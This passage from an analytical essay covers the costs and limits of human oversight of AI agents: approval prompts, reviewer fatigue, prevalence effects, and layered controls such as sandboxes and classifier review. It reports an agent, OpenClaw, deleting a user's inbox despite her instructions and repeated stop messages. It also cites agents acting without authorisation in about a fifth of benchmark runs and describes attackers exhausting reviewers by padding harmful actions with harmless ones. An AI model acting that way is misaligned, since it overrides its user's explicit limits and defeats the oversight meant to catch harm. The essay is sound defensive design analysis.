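The harm often falls on someone other than the person who answers the prompt. Herley observed that banks refunded most victims of online fraud, so a customer who ignored advice about phishing risked little money. His phishing total included all direct losses no matter who bore them, but who bears them affects how an individual behaves. Suppose deleting the server branches would take four hours from each of five colleagues, worth $1,800 in all, and the engineer would spend half an hour apologizing, worth $45. At a risk of 1 in 100 and 13.6% detection, careful review breaks even when the harm is $147, so it is worth it to the company but not to an engineer who counts only personal costs. The company should use $1,800 when it decides whether to show the prompt, but the engineer may review it as if only $45 were at stake.

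Rare disasters are harder to handle. Imagine that 99 out of 100 harmful actions cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $2 million. The average harm is then about $20,100, and a prompt for an action with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being harmful pays for itself if users detect at least 13.6% of harmful actions. Without the disaster, the average harm is $100 and the prompt is a clear waste. The disaster would occur only once in a million prompts on average. The company in the previous section, whose 50 engineers answer 60,000 prompts a month, would wait about 17 months for one on average, so it could learn very little from a year of clean logs. Willison has this kind of event in mind when he predicts a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, named after the space shuttle lost in 1986 following a run of successful flights.

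Herley complained that security experts promote their advice by describing the worst case, although users experience the average. The worst case is not typical, as he said, but an honest average must still include it at its true frequency. A company might also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a ruinous one, as people do when they buy insurance. But a prompt that catches only 13.6% of disasters provides little of that protection. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves, which makes sense only if they review much more carefully than the testers in its experiment did.

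Designers often don't know p, but they can calculate how high it must be for a prompt to be worth its cost. For an action that could do $10,000 of damage, at 13.6% detection, the threshold is about 1 harmful action in 6,800. A designer may be able to tell that deletions on a shared server are well above that threshold and test runs well below it without knowing either rate. Measuring a low rate takes a lot of data. If a check of n actions finds no harmful ones, p is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so it takes 30,000 harmless actions of one kind to show that the risk is under 1 in 10,000.

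People also disagree about which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, and Turan chose mostly difficult cases, so human reviewers would surely agree more often about routine prompts. But an organisation still has to decide what it counts as harm before it can estimate p.

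An agent may not be able to judge reliably when a question is worth asking. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), one method had a model estimate how much the answer to a question would clarify what the user needed. Among the questions the method approved, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.00 with a separate judgement of the questions' value. The questions were about the task and were not permission prompts, so the result is only a caution. *Act or Escalate?* proves that losses rise steadily as an AI's estimate of its own accuracy gets further from the truth, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

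The break-even test treats each action separately, but an early mistake can spread through later actions that build on it, which is a reason to ask more often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its examples, the best policy reviews 22% of actions when the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and 92% when it is four-fifths. The break-even test would justify none of these reviews, because the basic harm is less than the cost of a review in both cases. The model assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, and its figures depend heavily on how fast errors are assumed to spread. Still, H should include the damage that a mistake does later in the task, which may be most of the harm when an agent works unattended for hours.

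### Whether people really weigh the costs

Herley also argued that users understand the risks better than the experts do, and that their behaviour shows it. The test does not depend on this claim.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*. They gave people a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money, told them the exact chance that it would be hacked, and offered them login codes by text message as extra protection. Of the 125 people who finished the first round, 48% made the choice that was worth more to them once the researchers had priced their time. In the second round, 58% did. People chose worst when the risk was lowest. In that condition the codes always cost more than they saved, but only 33% of people declined them in the first round. Herley's account, in which people reject bad bargains, would not predict that. People's first-round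 choices were the best predictor of their second-round choices, which looks more like habit than calculation.

People who oversee agents may not be weighing effort against benefit either. The practitioners in "Let the Agent Do It?" described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In a short published debate with Herley, an opponent offered another explanation, that employees ignore security advice mainly because they think security shouldn't be their job.

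Some users seem to have made the trade that Herley described. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, accepting the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show that these users chose badly, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. A designer can rely on Herley's account to predict that people will evade prompts that take too much effort, but it is much weaker evidence that those prompts are worthless.

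### Too much advice, and the instruction to check everything

Later studies have supported Herley's complaint that advice accumulates and nobody ranks it. Reeder, Ion and Consolvo (2017), in *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online*, asked 231 security experts for the three most important pieces of advice for a user with little technical knowledge, and found no consensus. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, found 374 separate pieces of advice in 1,264 documents, 205 of which came from the United States government. The 41 experts who rated the advice considered 89% of it effective and placed 118 items among the top five things that a user should do.

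That last figure somewhat overstates the confusion. The experts rated items in batches of ten, and each saw on average about 38 of the 374, so they could not compare the whole list. But Reeder and colleagues let experts name whatever advice they liked and still found little agreement. Some of the experts' advice was also out of date. All the experts who rated the advice to change passwords only if they are compromised called it harmful, although official American guidance by then recommended it. Redmiles and colleagues suggest that experts find it hard to drop any advice because they can rarely prove it useless. They want researchers to measure which habits reduce harm and to recommend the smallest set that does the most good.

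In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley (2014) puts the burden of proof on whoever asks users for more attention. He told Dark Reading that experts can cite data when they tell people not to drive after six beers, and should be able to do the same when they tell people to use an eight-character password. He also proposes that new demands on users be "effort-neutral", so that anyone who adds one has to remove equal effort elsewhere. An agent designer who added a prompt would then have to remove an old one that takes as long to answer. Another of his rules is never to give an order you know people will disobey.

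Many organisations break that rule when they tell staff to check all AI output. Suppose an employee gets 40 drafts, summaries and answers a day from an AI system and spends two minutes checking each. The checks take 80 minutes a day and, at $90 an hour, cost $3 each. If 1 item in 50 contains an error that matters and a check finds half of those errors, an error has to cost more than $300 to justify the checking. If a typical error takes half an hour to fix later, each check takes 120 seconds and saves an average of 18 (1/50 × 1/2 × 30 minutes). A wrong price in a customer's contract could easily cost more than $300, unlike a clumsy sentence in internal meeting notes.

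Employees may not even do the checking that the instruction requires. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested programmers on tasks where an agent's code sometimes contained a hidden defect. It separates three things that people call oversight: how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did (such as running extra tests), and whether they found and fixed the defect. Only the last counts towards d. An employee who skims all 40 items may honestly report having checked everything.

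Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson calculated what an organisation could gain by having only some workers use login codes. Their example was an online job platform with hypothetical but plausible risks of hacking. If everyone used the codes, each 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to avoid $148 of losses. If only the workers whose expected savings exceeded the cost of their time used them, the total cost would fall to $32 and the losses avoided to $128. An employer could apply the same idea to AI output by naming the few kinds that staff must check, such as prices and contract terms sent to customers, and telling them they may skim the rest.

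## Setting a load that people can carry

Each permission prompt can be worth the interruption even when a person gets too many of them. A person's oversight load is the number of oversight decisions they face in a period and the time those decisions take. The 50 engineers in the earlier example each answer 60 prompts a day, which takes 8 minutes if each prompt takes 8 seconds. That is a small part of a workday, but people can run out of patience and attention long before they run out of time, and a designer has to find out when that happens.

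### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees at two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed a rule's drawbacks for them against its benefits to themselves and, as they saw it, to the organisation. They considered the drawbacks they expected as well as those they had already experienced, so a procedure with a reputation for being slow could put people off before they tried it.

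Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance wanes. They argued that an organisation should manage this limited willingness like a financial budget and use it where compliance matters most. The organisation can also move the threshold somewhat by changing how employees see the burdens and benefits of complying.

All of an organisation's security demands use up the same limited supply of employees' time and patience. An engineer who has spent the morning resetting a password and finishing compulsory training has less patience left for an agent's prompts, and the agent's designer knows nothing about either task. *By revisiting security training through economics principles*, a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, suggests documenting employees' "security diet" to see where their time for security goes. Staff often have to take that time from the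 job they are paid to do.

An engineer who runs out of patience with an agent's approval prompts can't skip them the way an employee can skip security training, because the prompts hold up the agent. The engineer will probably switch to a mode that doesn't require approval, or approve without reading. Unlike skipped training, which leaves a gap in the records, an approval given without reading looks the same in the log as a careful one.

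Developers seem to ration their care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. Most developers were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, and 147 of 201 knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, but those who did were no more careful when approving actions. The survey didn't test the budget idea, and some developers may simply expect to catch problems later, when they read the code. Still, the results suggest that repeating warnings about the dangers won't help much.

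### What password rules cost staff

For *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies* (2010), Inglesant and Sasse had 32 staff at two organisations keep a diary of their password use for a working week, then interviewed them. One organisation, a university, required 7 or 8 characters of at least three kinds, made staff change their password every four months, and rejected any password similar to the previous 12. The other, a financial services company, required a change every 90 days but accepted a small variation on the old password.

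Nine of the 15 university participants admitted writing down their main password, at least while learning it. Nobody at the financial company did. The university's rule made passwords harder to guess but also more likely to be on a piece of paper that someone could find.

Anyone at the university who forgot a password had to contact the helpdesk and then wait up to two hours for the new one to work everywhere. One participant kept putting off a compulsory password change for fear of losing those two hours. A log of helpdesk calls would not have shown this burden, because the participant was avoiding the call.

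The number of demands was a poor guide to the burden. Of the 982 diary entries that Inglesant and Sasse could analyse, the largest group, 317, came from staff at the financial company unlocking their computers. These staff said it hardly interrupted them, since they were coming back from a break anyway. People who had to put a password on a file before sending it were often rushing to meet a deadline, and some used the first word they saw, such as the name on a passing truck. An engineer may likewise give five prompts more thought after lunch than in the last minutes before a release, though nobody in this study was overseeing an agent.

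Interviews and diaries are good at uncovering workarounds and people's reasons for them, but they can't show how common a workaround is. These 32 people were volunteers, and 12 of the 17 at the financial company belonged to its security team. Participants may also have kept quiet about their worst habits, and Inglesant and Sasse say their method revealed general practices better than specific events. The two organisations differed in much more than their password rules, so the rules may not fully explain why people at one wrote passwords down more than people at the other.

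Neither study measured where the limit lies. The reasons seventeen people gave are decent evidence that one exists, but a designer can't use them to calculate a number of prompts per day.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

The compliance budget describes people who weigh up effort, at least roughly. Habituation happens without this weighing, so it affects conscientious overseers too. According to the theory most of this research uses, the brain builds a model of something when it first sees it, compares what it sees later with that model, and responds less if they match.

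This suggests changing how a warning looks each time it appears. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tested such a warning in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), using brain scans and mouse tracking, and found that people habituated to it substantially less than to conventional warnings. Much of the same group then ran two longer experiments, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018).

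In one study, 15 people lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five days. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, another 20 in four different forms, and pictures of ordinary software. On average, their eyes came to rest on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed form. The researchers added new pictures every day to separate habituation from tiredness, which would have dulled the response to the new pictures too.

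The other experiment measured whether people obey warnings, which a brain scan can't show. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to choose and install three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had passed a quiz on them. One group saw warnings that always looked the same, and the other saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. Both groups rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start. After three weeks, the first group rejected 55% and the second rejected 76%.

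These students saw fewer than five warnings a day, yet the rejection rate in the group with the unchanging warning still fell by 32 percentage points. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning cut that group's odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 2.7%. The odds were higher for a warning that came straight after a night's rest, by enough to offset the decline from about 29 warnings, but this estimate is very imprecise. A cap on daily prompts may therefore slow habituation without stopping it.

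Some of the decline may have had nothing to do with attention, since students who installed a dangerous app and suffered no harm had a reason to worry less about the next one. But both groups had that experience, and students were randomly assigned to them, so the 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that appearance matters. Three weeks is too short to tell whether people eventually get used to variety as well.

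People can also notice a warning without taking in its content. In an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An engineer who has allowed five routine prompts is in much the same position when the next one is a request to delete server branches.

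Evidence from the oversight of agents points the same way but is weaker. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth. Over the same months, reviewers in the same projects became less willing to approve code written by people, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers could have approved more and commented less because they trusted better agents or because they had stopped looking.

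### Why rare threats are easy to miss

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate for dangerous items rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

Searchers who rarely find a target need more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop looking sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that past studies consistently attribute their extra misses mainly to changes like these in how people decide, rather than to a reduced ability to tell targets from harmless items.

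An overseer's detection rate can therefore halve without any loss of skill. The team in the earlier example refused 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gave it a sensitivity score of 1.64. Suppose that months without an incident make the team more reluctant to refuse requests, until it refuses only 1% of harmless ones. With the same score, it would now refuse about 25% of harmful ones. The team would seem easier to work with, and its members might feel more experienced.

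Feedback can make this worse. In one study of spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues explain that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people to expect nothing. An engineer probably learns something similar each time an approved command runs and nothing breaks.

The obvious ways to stop people missing rare targets have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts, including making people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Adding a three-second delay to the "yes" button therefore probably won't help much.

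Becker and colleagues improved detection without more false alarms, but they added 50 extra targets to every 250 real trials. At that rate, an engineer who answers 60 real prompts a day would also get 12 fake ones. Four planted tests a month are enough for a company to measure detection but almost certainly too few to improve it, because the benefit seems to come from believing that targets are common. "Comparing Breast Screening Protocols" found that inserting known cases into breast screening was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

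A designer can change the share of harmful requests among those that people see. If 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful and software safely handles 900 harmless ones, the overseer sees 2 harmful requests in 100, ten times the original rate. If the software instead blocks one of the harmful requests and passes on everything else, the overseer sees 1 in 999. Blocking that request is still worthwhile, but it makes the overseer more likely to miss the other one.

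People still miss many threats when threats are common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players had little at stake beyond a score, and the time pressure was artificial.

### Alert fatigue among full-time reviewers

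Giving oversight to specialists may not avoid these problems. Analysts in security operations centres have done comparable work for years, and they suffer from alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with handling too many alerts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied analysts' views of false alarms and wrote of "alarm burnout". The researchers expect tools to reduce this burnout and improve decisions if the alarms are meaningful and analysts can interpret them. Their study was qualitative, so it can't show how many attacks tired analysts miss.

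Making security someone's main job should ease the strain on their compliance budget, but it does little to keep them from missing rare targets. The radiologists who missed so many cancers in the earlier breast-scan experiment were full-time professionals. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which radiologists and airport officers showed much the same prevalence effects as novices.

Attackers can also create load on purpose. Turan notes that setting off large numbers of harmless alerts to hide a real attack is a well-known tactic in security operations. Someone who can influence an agent, for instance through text on a web page, could try the same tactic on the agent's overseer.

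### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's simulation shows how asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. An automated guard scores the risk of 125 agent actions and either allows each one or escalates it, meaning that it passes the action to a person. By Turan's own labels, 83 of the actions are dangerous. The reviewer's reliability, or the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews the person has done:

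r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of the current review and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review, reaches 0.5 at the fiftieth, and stays at 0.2 from the sixty-fifth onwards.

Turan varied how much the guard escalated and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the guard had allowed them or the reviewer had missed them.

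| Capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than the best setting. This result follows from the decline in reliability that Turan assumed, as Turan acknowledges. If reliability never fell, each extra escalation could only catch more, and escalating everything would be safest. Nobody fitted the slope, the floor or the capacity to data from real people.

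As in the previous section's estimate, extra requests do harm only if they are safer than the ones they delay. Suppose 25 requests in a session carry some risk and 40 carry none. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees only the risky requests, each gets perfect attention. If the reviewer sees all 65 in random order, average reliability is 75%, so a quarter of any harmful actions pass. If all 65 were equally risky, reviewing them all would catch more harm than reviewing only 25.

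*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from another simulation, in which each prompt in a session of ten tasks makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies changed with how strong the researchers assumed fatigue to be. They conclude that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, again with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 its chance of success had reached roughly 80%, the same maximum as under the 88% policy. An attacker who can add unlimited harmless actions will eventually exhaust this reviewer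 under either policy.

The most important assumption for a designer is that the reviewer starts out perfect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The table below compares a reviewer who starts out perfect with those testers, in the session with 25 risky requests and 40 safe ones. The testers' figures are again based on the assumption that their refusal rate falls steadily to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stays there.

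| Reviewer | Average detection rate with 25 requests | Average detection rate with all 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's assumed reviewer | 100% | 75% |
| Reviewer based on Anthropic's testers | 14% | 10% |

Reducing the load helps both reviewers, but the one based on the testers still misses 86% of harmful requests. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and would have refused about 17% if they had given every prompt the attention they gave early ones. Engineers protecting their own code may start from a much higher rate, so fatigue may also lower it more. A lighter load can at best keep people as good as they are when fresh. If that isn't good enough, something else about the request has to change.

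Designers also can't assume that people examine requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who answered a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw, while those who saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them approved 66.8%. Because the second group's rules determined which actions they saw, those actions may have been harder to judge or more acceptable to them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that seeing fewer prompts made people either more or less careful.

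### Finding a local limit

No study supports a universal limit, such as 20 prompts a day. The students with the unchanging warning became much less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day, and Turan's capacities of 10, 25 and 50 are inputs to a simulation. People also differ widely. In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, some by blocking nearly everything, and 7% approved every command. The kind of request matters too. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that would have accessed things outside the task, such as stored credentials.

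An organisation can estimate its own limit from planted tests. At four tests per engineer a month, the company with 50 engineers would collect 600 results in three months. The example results below are invented.

1. Decide how low detection can fall before a prompt stops being worthwhile. The break-even test from the previous section gives this as c ÷ (p × H), the cost of a review divided by the chance of harm times its size. If a review costs $0.20 and the action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 of damage, the minimum is 40%.

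2. Spread the tests at random across the day, and record how many prompts the engineer had already answered. It is also worth recording the time since the last break and how many weeks the engineer has used the agent, because rest and long exposure both affected people in the phone experiment.

3. Group the results by the number of prompts already answered. Suppose the company gets 150 results in each group:

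| Prompts already answered that day | Planted commands refused | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 62% | 8 |
| 10–19 | 58% | 8 |
| 20–39 | 50% | 8 |
| 40–59 | 36% | 8 |

4. Set a provisional limit where detection is still clearly above the minimum. In the group from 20 to 39, the low end of the margin is 42%, so the company could start with 40 prompts a day. The true margins are somewhat wider, because each engineer supplies about three results per group. A cautious company would choose 30.

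5. Check whether the load is really the cause. Engineers answer their last prompts late in the day, when they may be tired for other reasons. The company can pick 25 engineers at random, limit them to 40 prompts a day for two months, and put both groups' planted tests in the last hour of work. If the load causes the decline, the limited group should refuse about 50% and the others about 36%. With 200 results in each group, the company would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

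6. Count the harm in the requests that people no longer see. With the figures above, engineers who answer all 60 prompts refuse 48.7% of harmful requests on average, and those who answer only the first 40 refuse 55%. If nothing else checks the other 20, the limit makes the company safer only if those 20 contain less than about 11.5% of the harmful actions. Dropping 20 at random would remove a third of them, and total detection would fall to about 37%. The company therefore has to choose which prompts to drop by their risk.

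7. Repeat the measurement every few months, and whenever the agent or its prompts change. In the phone experiment, care declined over three weeks although the daily load stayed about the same, so a limit that works for new users may be too high for the same people later.

The measurement may also show that no limit is low enough. If engineers refused only 17% of planted commands among their first ten prompts of the day, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, they would fall below the 40% minimum before fatigue could build up, and cutting the limit from 40 prompts to 10 wouldn't help. The company would have to make requests easier to judge or stop relying on a person to catch the bad ones.

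## Removing requests that should not reach a person

A designer can reduce an overseer's workload without losing protection if something else deals with the risk. Security designers have done this on a large scale at least twice, with password rules and browser certificate warnings.

### Password rules that experts withdrew

For decades, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months so that anyone who had stolen a password would lose access. This policy works only if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) measured how often a thief could guess it. They obtained scrambled password histories for 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a change every three months, and cracked enough of them to study 7,752 accounts. Then they wrote a program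 that takes an old password and tries small edits, such as changing "1" to "2" or "!" to "@", starting with the edits that had worked best on other accounts.

The program found a later password for 41% of the accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker on a live login page gets only a few guesses, but a short list of edits broke 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. With a strict limit of five guesses, it broke 13%.

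The study left out accounts whose passwords the researchers couldn't crack in the first place, so 41% is probably too high for users in general. If all 2,622 excluded accounts had resisted the attack, the figure would be 31%. Forced changes would therefore have shut out this attacker more often than not, but every user would have had to choose four new passwords a year. Zhang and colleagues suggested dropping forced changes. They also advised against using their program to reject predictable new passwords, because it would be hard to explain to users why their choice was unacceptable.

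In the *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* chapter of its guideline SP 800-63B, the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now bars organisations from requiring periodic password changes or a mixture of character types. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The 2017 version said only that organisations "should not" impose these rules, according to The Wiert Corner, a personal blog. Most of the work of protecting passwords has moved to the system, which must compare each new password with a list of common and stolen ones, limit wrong guesses, and store passwords in a form that makes cracking slow. Users still have to choose at least 15 characters if the password is their only protection.

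In the same chapter, NIST stops accepting login prompts that show a code on two devices and ask the user to approve if the codes match, because people may approve without comparing them. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop. Users now have to transfer the code from one device to the other, which they can't do by reflex.

### Finding the causes of false warnings

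Chrome's certificate warnings protect people when an attacker intercepts a connection, so Google couldn't simply withdraw them. Its engineers investigated why so many appeared when there was no attack. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark et al., 2017) analysed 361 million error reports that volunteers' browsers sent over a year. Security experts examined more than 2,000 reports by hand and wrote rules that identified a cause for 63% of all the reports.

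About half of the explained errors came from the user's own device or network rather than the website. A third of the warnings on Windows appeared because the computer's clock was wrong, which made valid certificates look out of date. On Android, 36% appeared because a website left out one of the certificates needed to prove its identity and Android, unlike Windows, didn't fetch it.

Chrome for Android began fetching missing certificates itself, and the share of warnings caused by missing certificates fell from 36% to 3%. When a device's clock was wrong, Chrome replaced the general warning with a message telling people to correct the time. People couldn't click through this message, so an attacker would gain nothing by imitating a clock error. They corrected the clock before dismissing the message in 53% of cases, compared with 3.9% with the general warning. Google also told three governments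 about faults on their websites, and the United States fixed several dozen sites.

Acer and colleagues expected four changes to Chrome to replace about a quarter of its certificate warnings. Their data can't show whether the changes let any attacks through, because an attacker who controls the network can also block the error reports the data comes from. But each change dealt with a specific, known cause, which is much safer than showing fewer warnings of every kind.

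Some websites don't let users decide whether to proceed past a certificate error. Under HTTP Strict Transport Security, a website can tell browsers to accept only secure connections. Microsoft's *Strict Transport Security* describes any certificate error as then "fatal without override", and the standard, *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012), has a section headed "No User Recourse". This suits a bank, because it knows what its certificate should look like and its customers don't, but if the bank lets its certificate expire, it locks out every customer.

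### An order of choices for an agent's action

A designer can treat an agent's actions the same way, asking a person only about the risks that nothing else handles well. It makes sense to consider the six options below in order. The first four follow fixed rules, so their results don't depend on how tired the user is or what the agent has read. The last two, automated review and human approval, depend on judgement, which can fail.

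1. Withhold the ability. An agent that is fixing a login test doesn't need a credential that can delete branches on a shared server. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the agent's reach, while a rule against certain commands leaves the tool available and blocks only the calls that match, according to Anthropic. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an AI industry body, describes a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials. This option typically fails when more powerful credentials are lying around, like those that the agent in Anthropic's log went looking for.

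2. Confine the agent to a sandbox. By default, Codex has no network access and can usually write only to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A faulty script can then damage the workspace but can't reach the server. The trouble is that ordinary work often needs the network. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and users who tire of this switch the sandbox off.

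3. Make the action reversible. Instead of deleting old branches, the agent could rename them and leave the deletion to a scheduled job 30 days later. A colleague who missed a branch could get it back in a minute. This fails when the saved copy leaves out the thing that matters. Git can't restore edits that the engineer never saved to it, for example, and some of its commands discard those edits without asking.

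4. Block the action outright. This suits actions that nobody should take through an agent. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block commands that delete a folder and everything in it, according to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site about companies that use the feature. In Claude Code such a rule holds in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. The usual weakness is that a rule matches the wording of a command and not its effect, so a short script that deletes the same folder may get through.

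5. Send the action to automated review. This suits actions that are harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one is a leak. The reviewer may fail by treating a loosely related instruction from the user as permission.

6. Ask a person. This makes sense when the answer depends on something that only the person knows, or when the agent would be speaking for them. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. The typical failure is the reflexive "yes".

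An agent that cleans up branches needs the ability to delete them, but the designer could make deletion reversible and have software review it. A prompt may then no longer pass the break-even test. If five colleagues would each spend one minute on repairs instead of four hours, the harm falls from $1,800 to $7.50. At a risk of 1 in 100, even an overseer who caught every mistake would save less, on average, than the prompt costs to read.

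### The agent that deleted an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account with a description of her screenshots. They show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

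Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue, and that her instruction was lost as a result. The same request had worked well on a test inbox, which was presumably too small to trigger compaction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) repeats this explanation but attributes it to her, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue also told another user she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand and might have missed one. When she later asked whether the agent remembered her original instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence about the cause, because her question had just brought the instruction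 up again.

A designer doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The rule existed only as text for the model to follow, and nothing in the software prevented a deletion when it didn't. Anthropic explains in its documentation that instructions to Claude shape what it tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to mail, it couldn't have deleted anything, even if it failed to follow her instruction.

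Her attempts to stop the agent failed for a similar reason. She sent messages to the model, which could continue despite them, and the agent stopped when she ended the program. A stop button should therefore halt the program directly and work from wherever the user is likely to be.

Agents exceed their instructions often enough that this incident shouldn't be dismissed as a fluke. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which four leading models did everyday tasks in a test environment. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user hadn't authorised. The researchers chose situations likely to tempt agents, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Agents that completed more of their tasks were no better at staying within their authority, which suggests that waiting for more capable models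 won't solve the problem.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode applies fixed rules before a model reviews any action. According to Anthropic, it first applies the user's rules about which actions to refuse or always ask about. It allows file reads, searches and most edits inside the project folder without review, along with commands covered by a narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter. It suspends rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as one that permits every command beginning with "python". Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

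The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from it, as well as the results of tool calls, because those results might contain an attacker's text. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up when the agent cancels a job that the user never named. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved edits.

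The classifier looks for more than twenty kinds of harmful action, such as mass deletion, switching off logs and running code from unfamiliar sources. It is supposed to judge what a command would do, so it should still catch a deletion wrapped in a script. Then it checks whether the user authorised this particular action. Anything the agent decided for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

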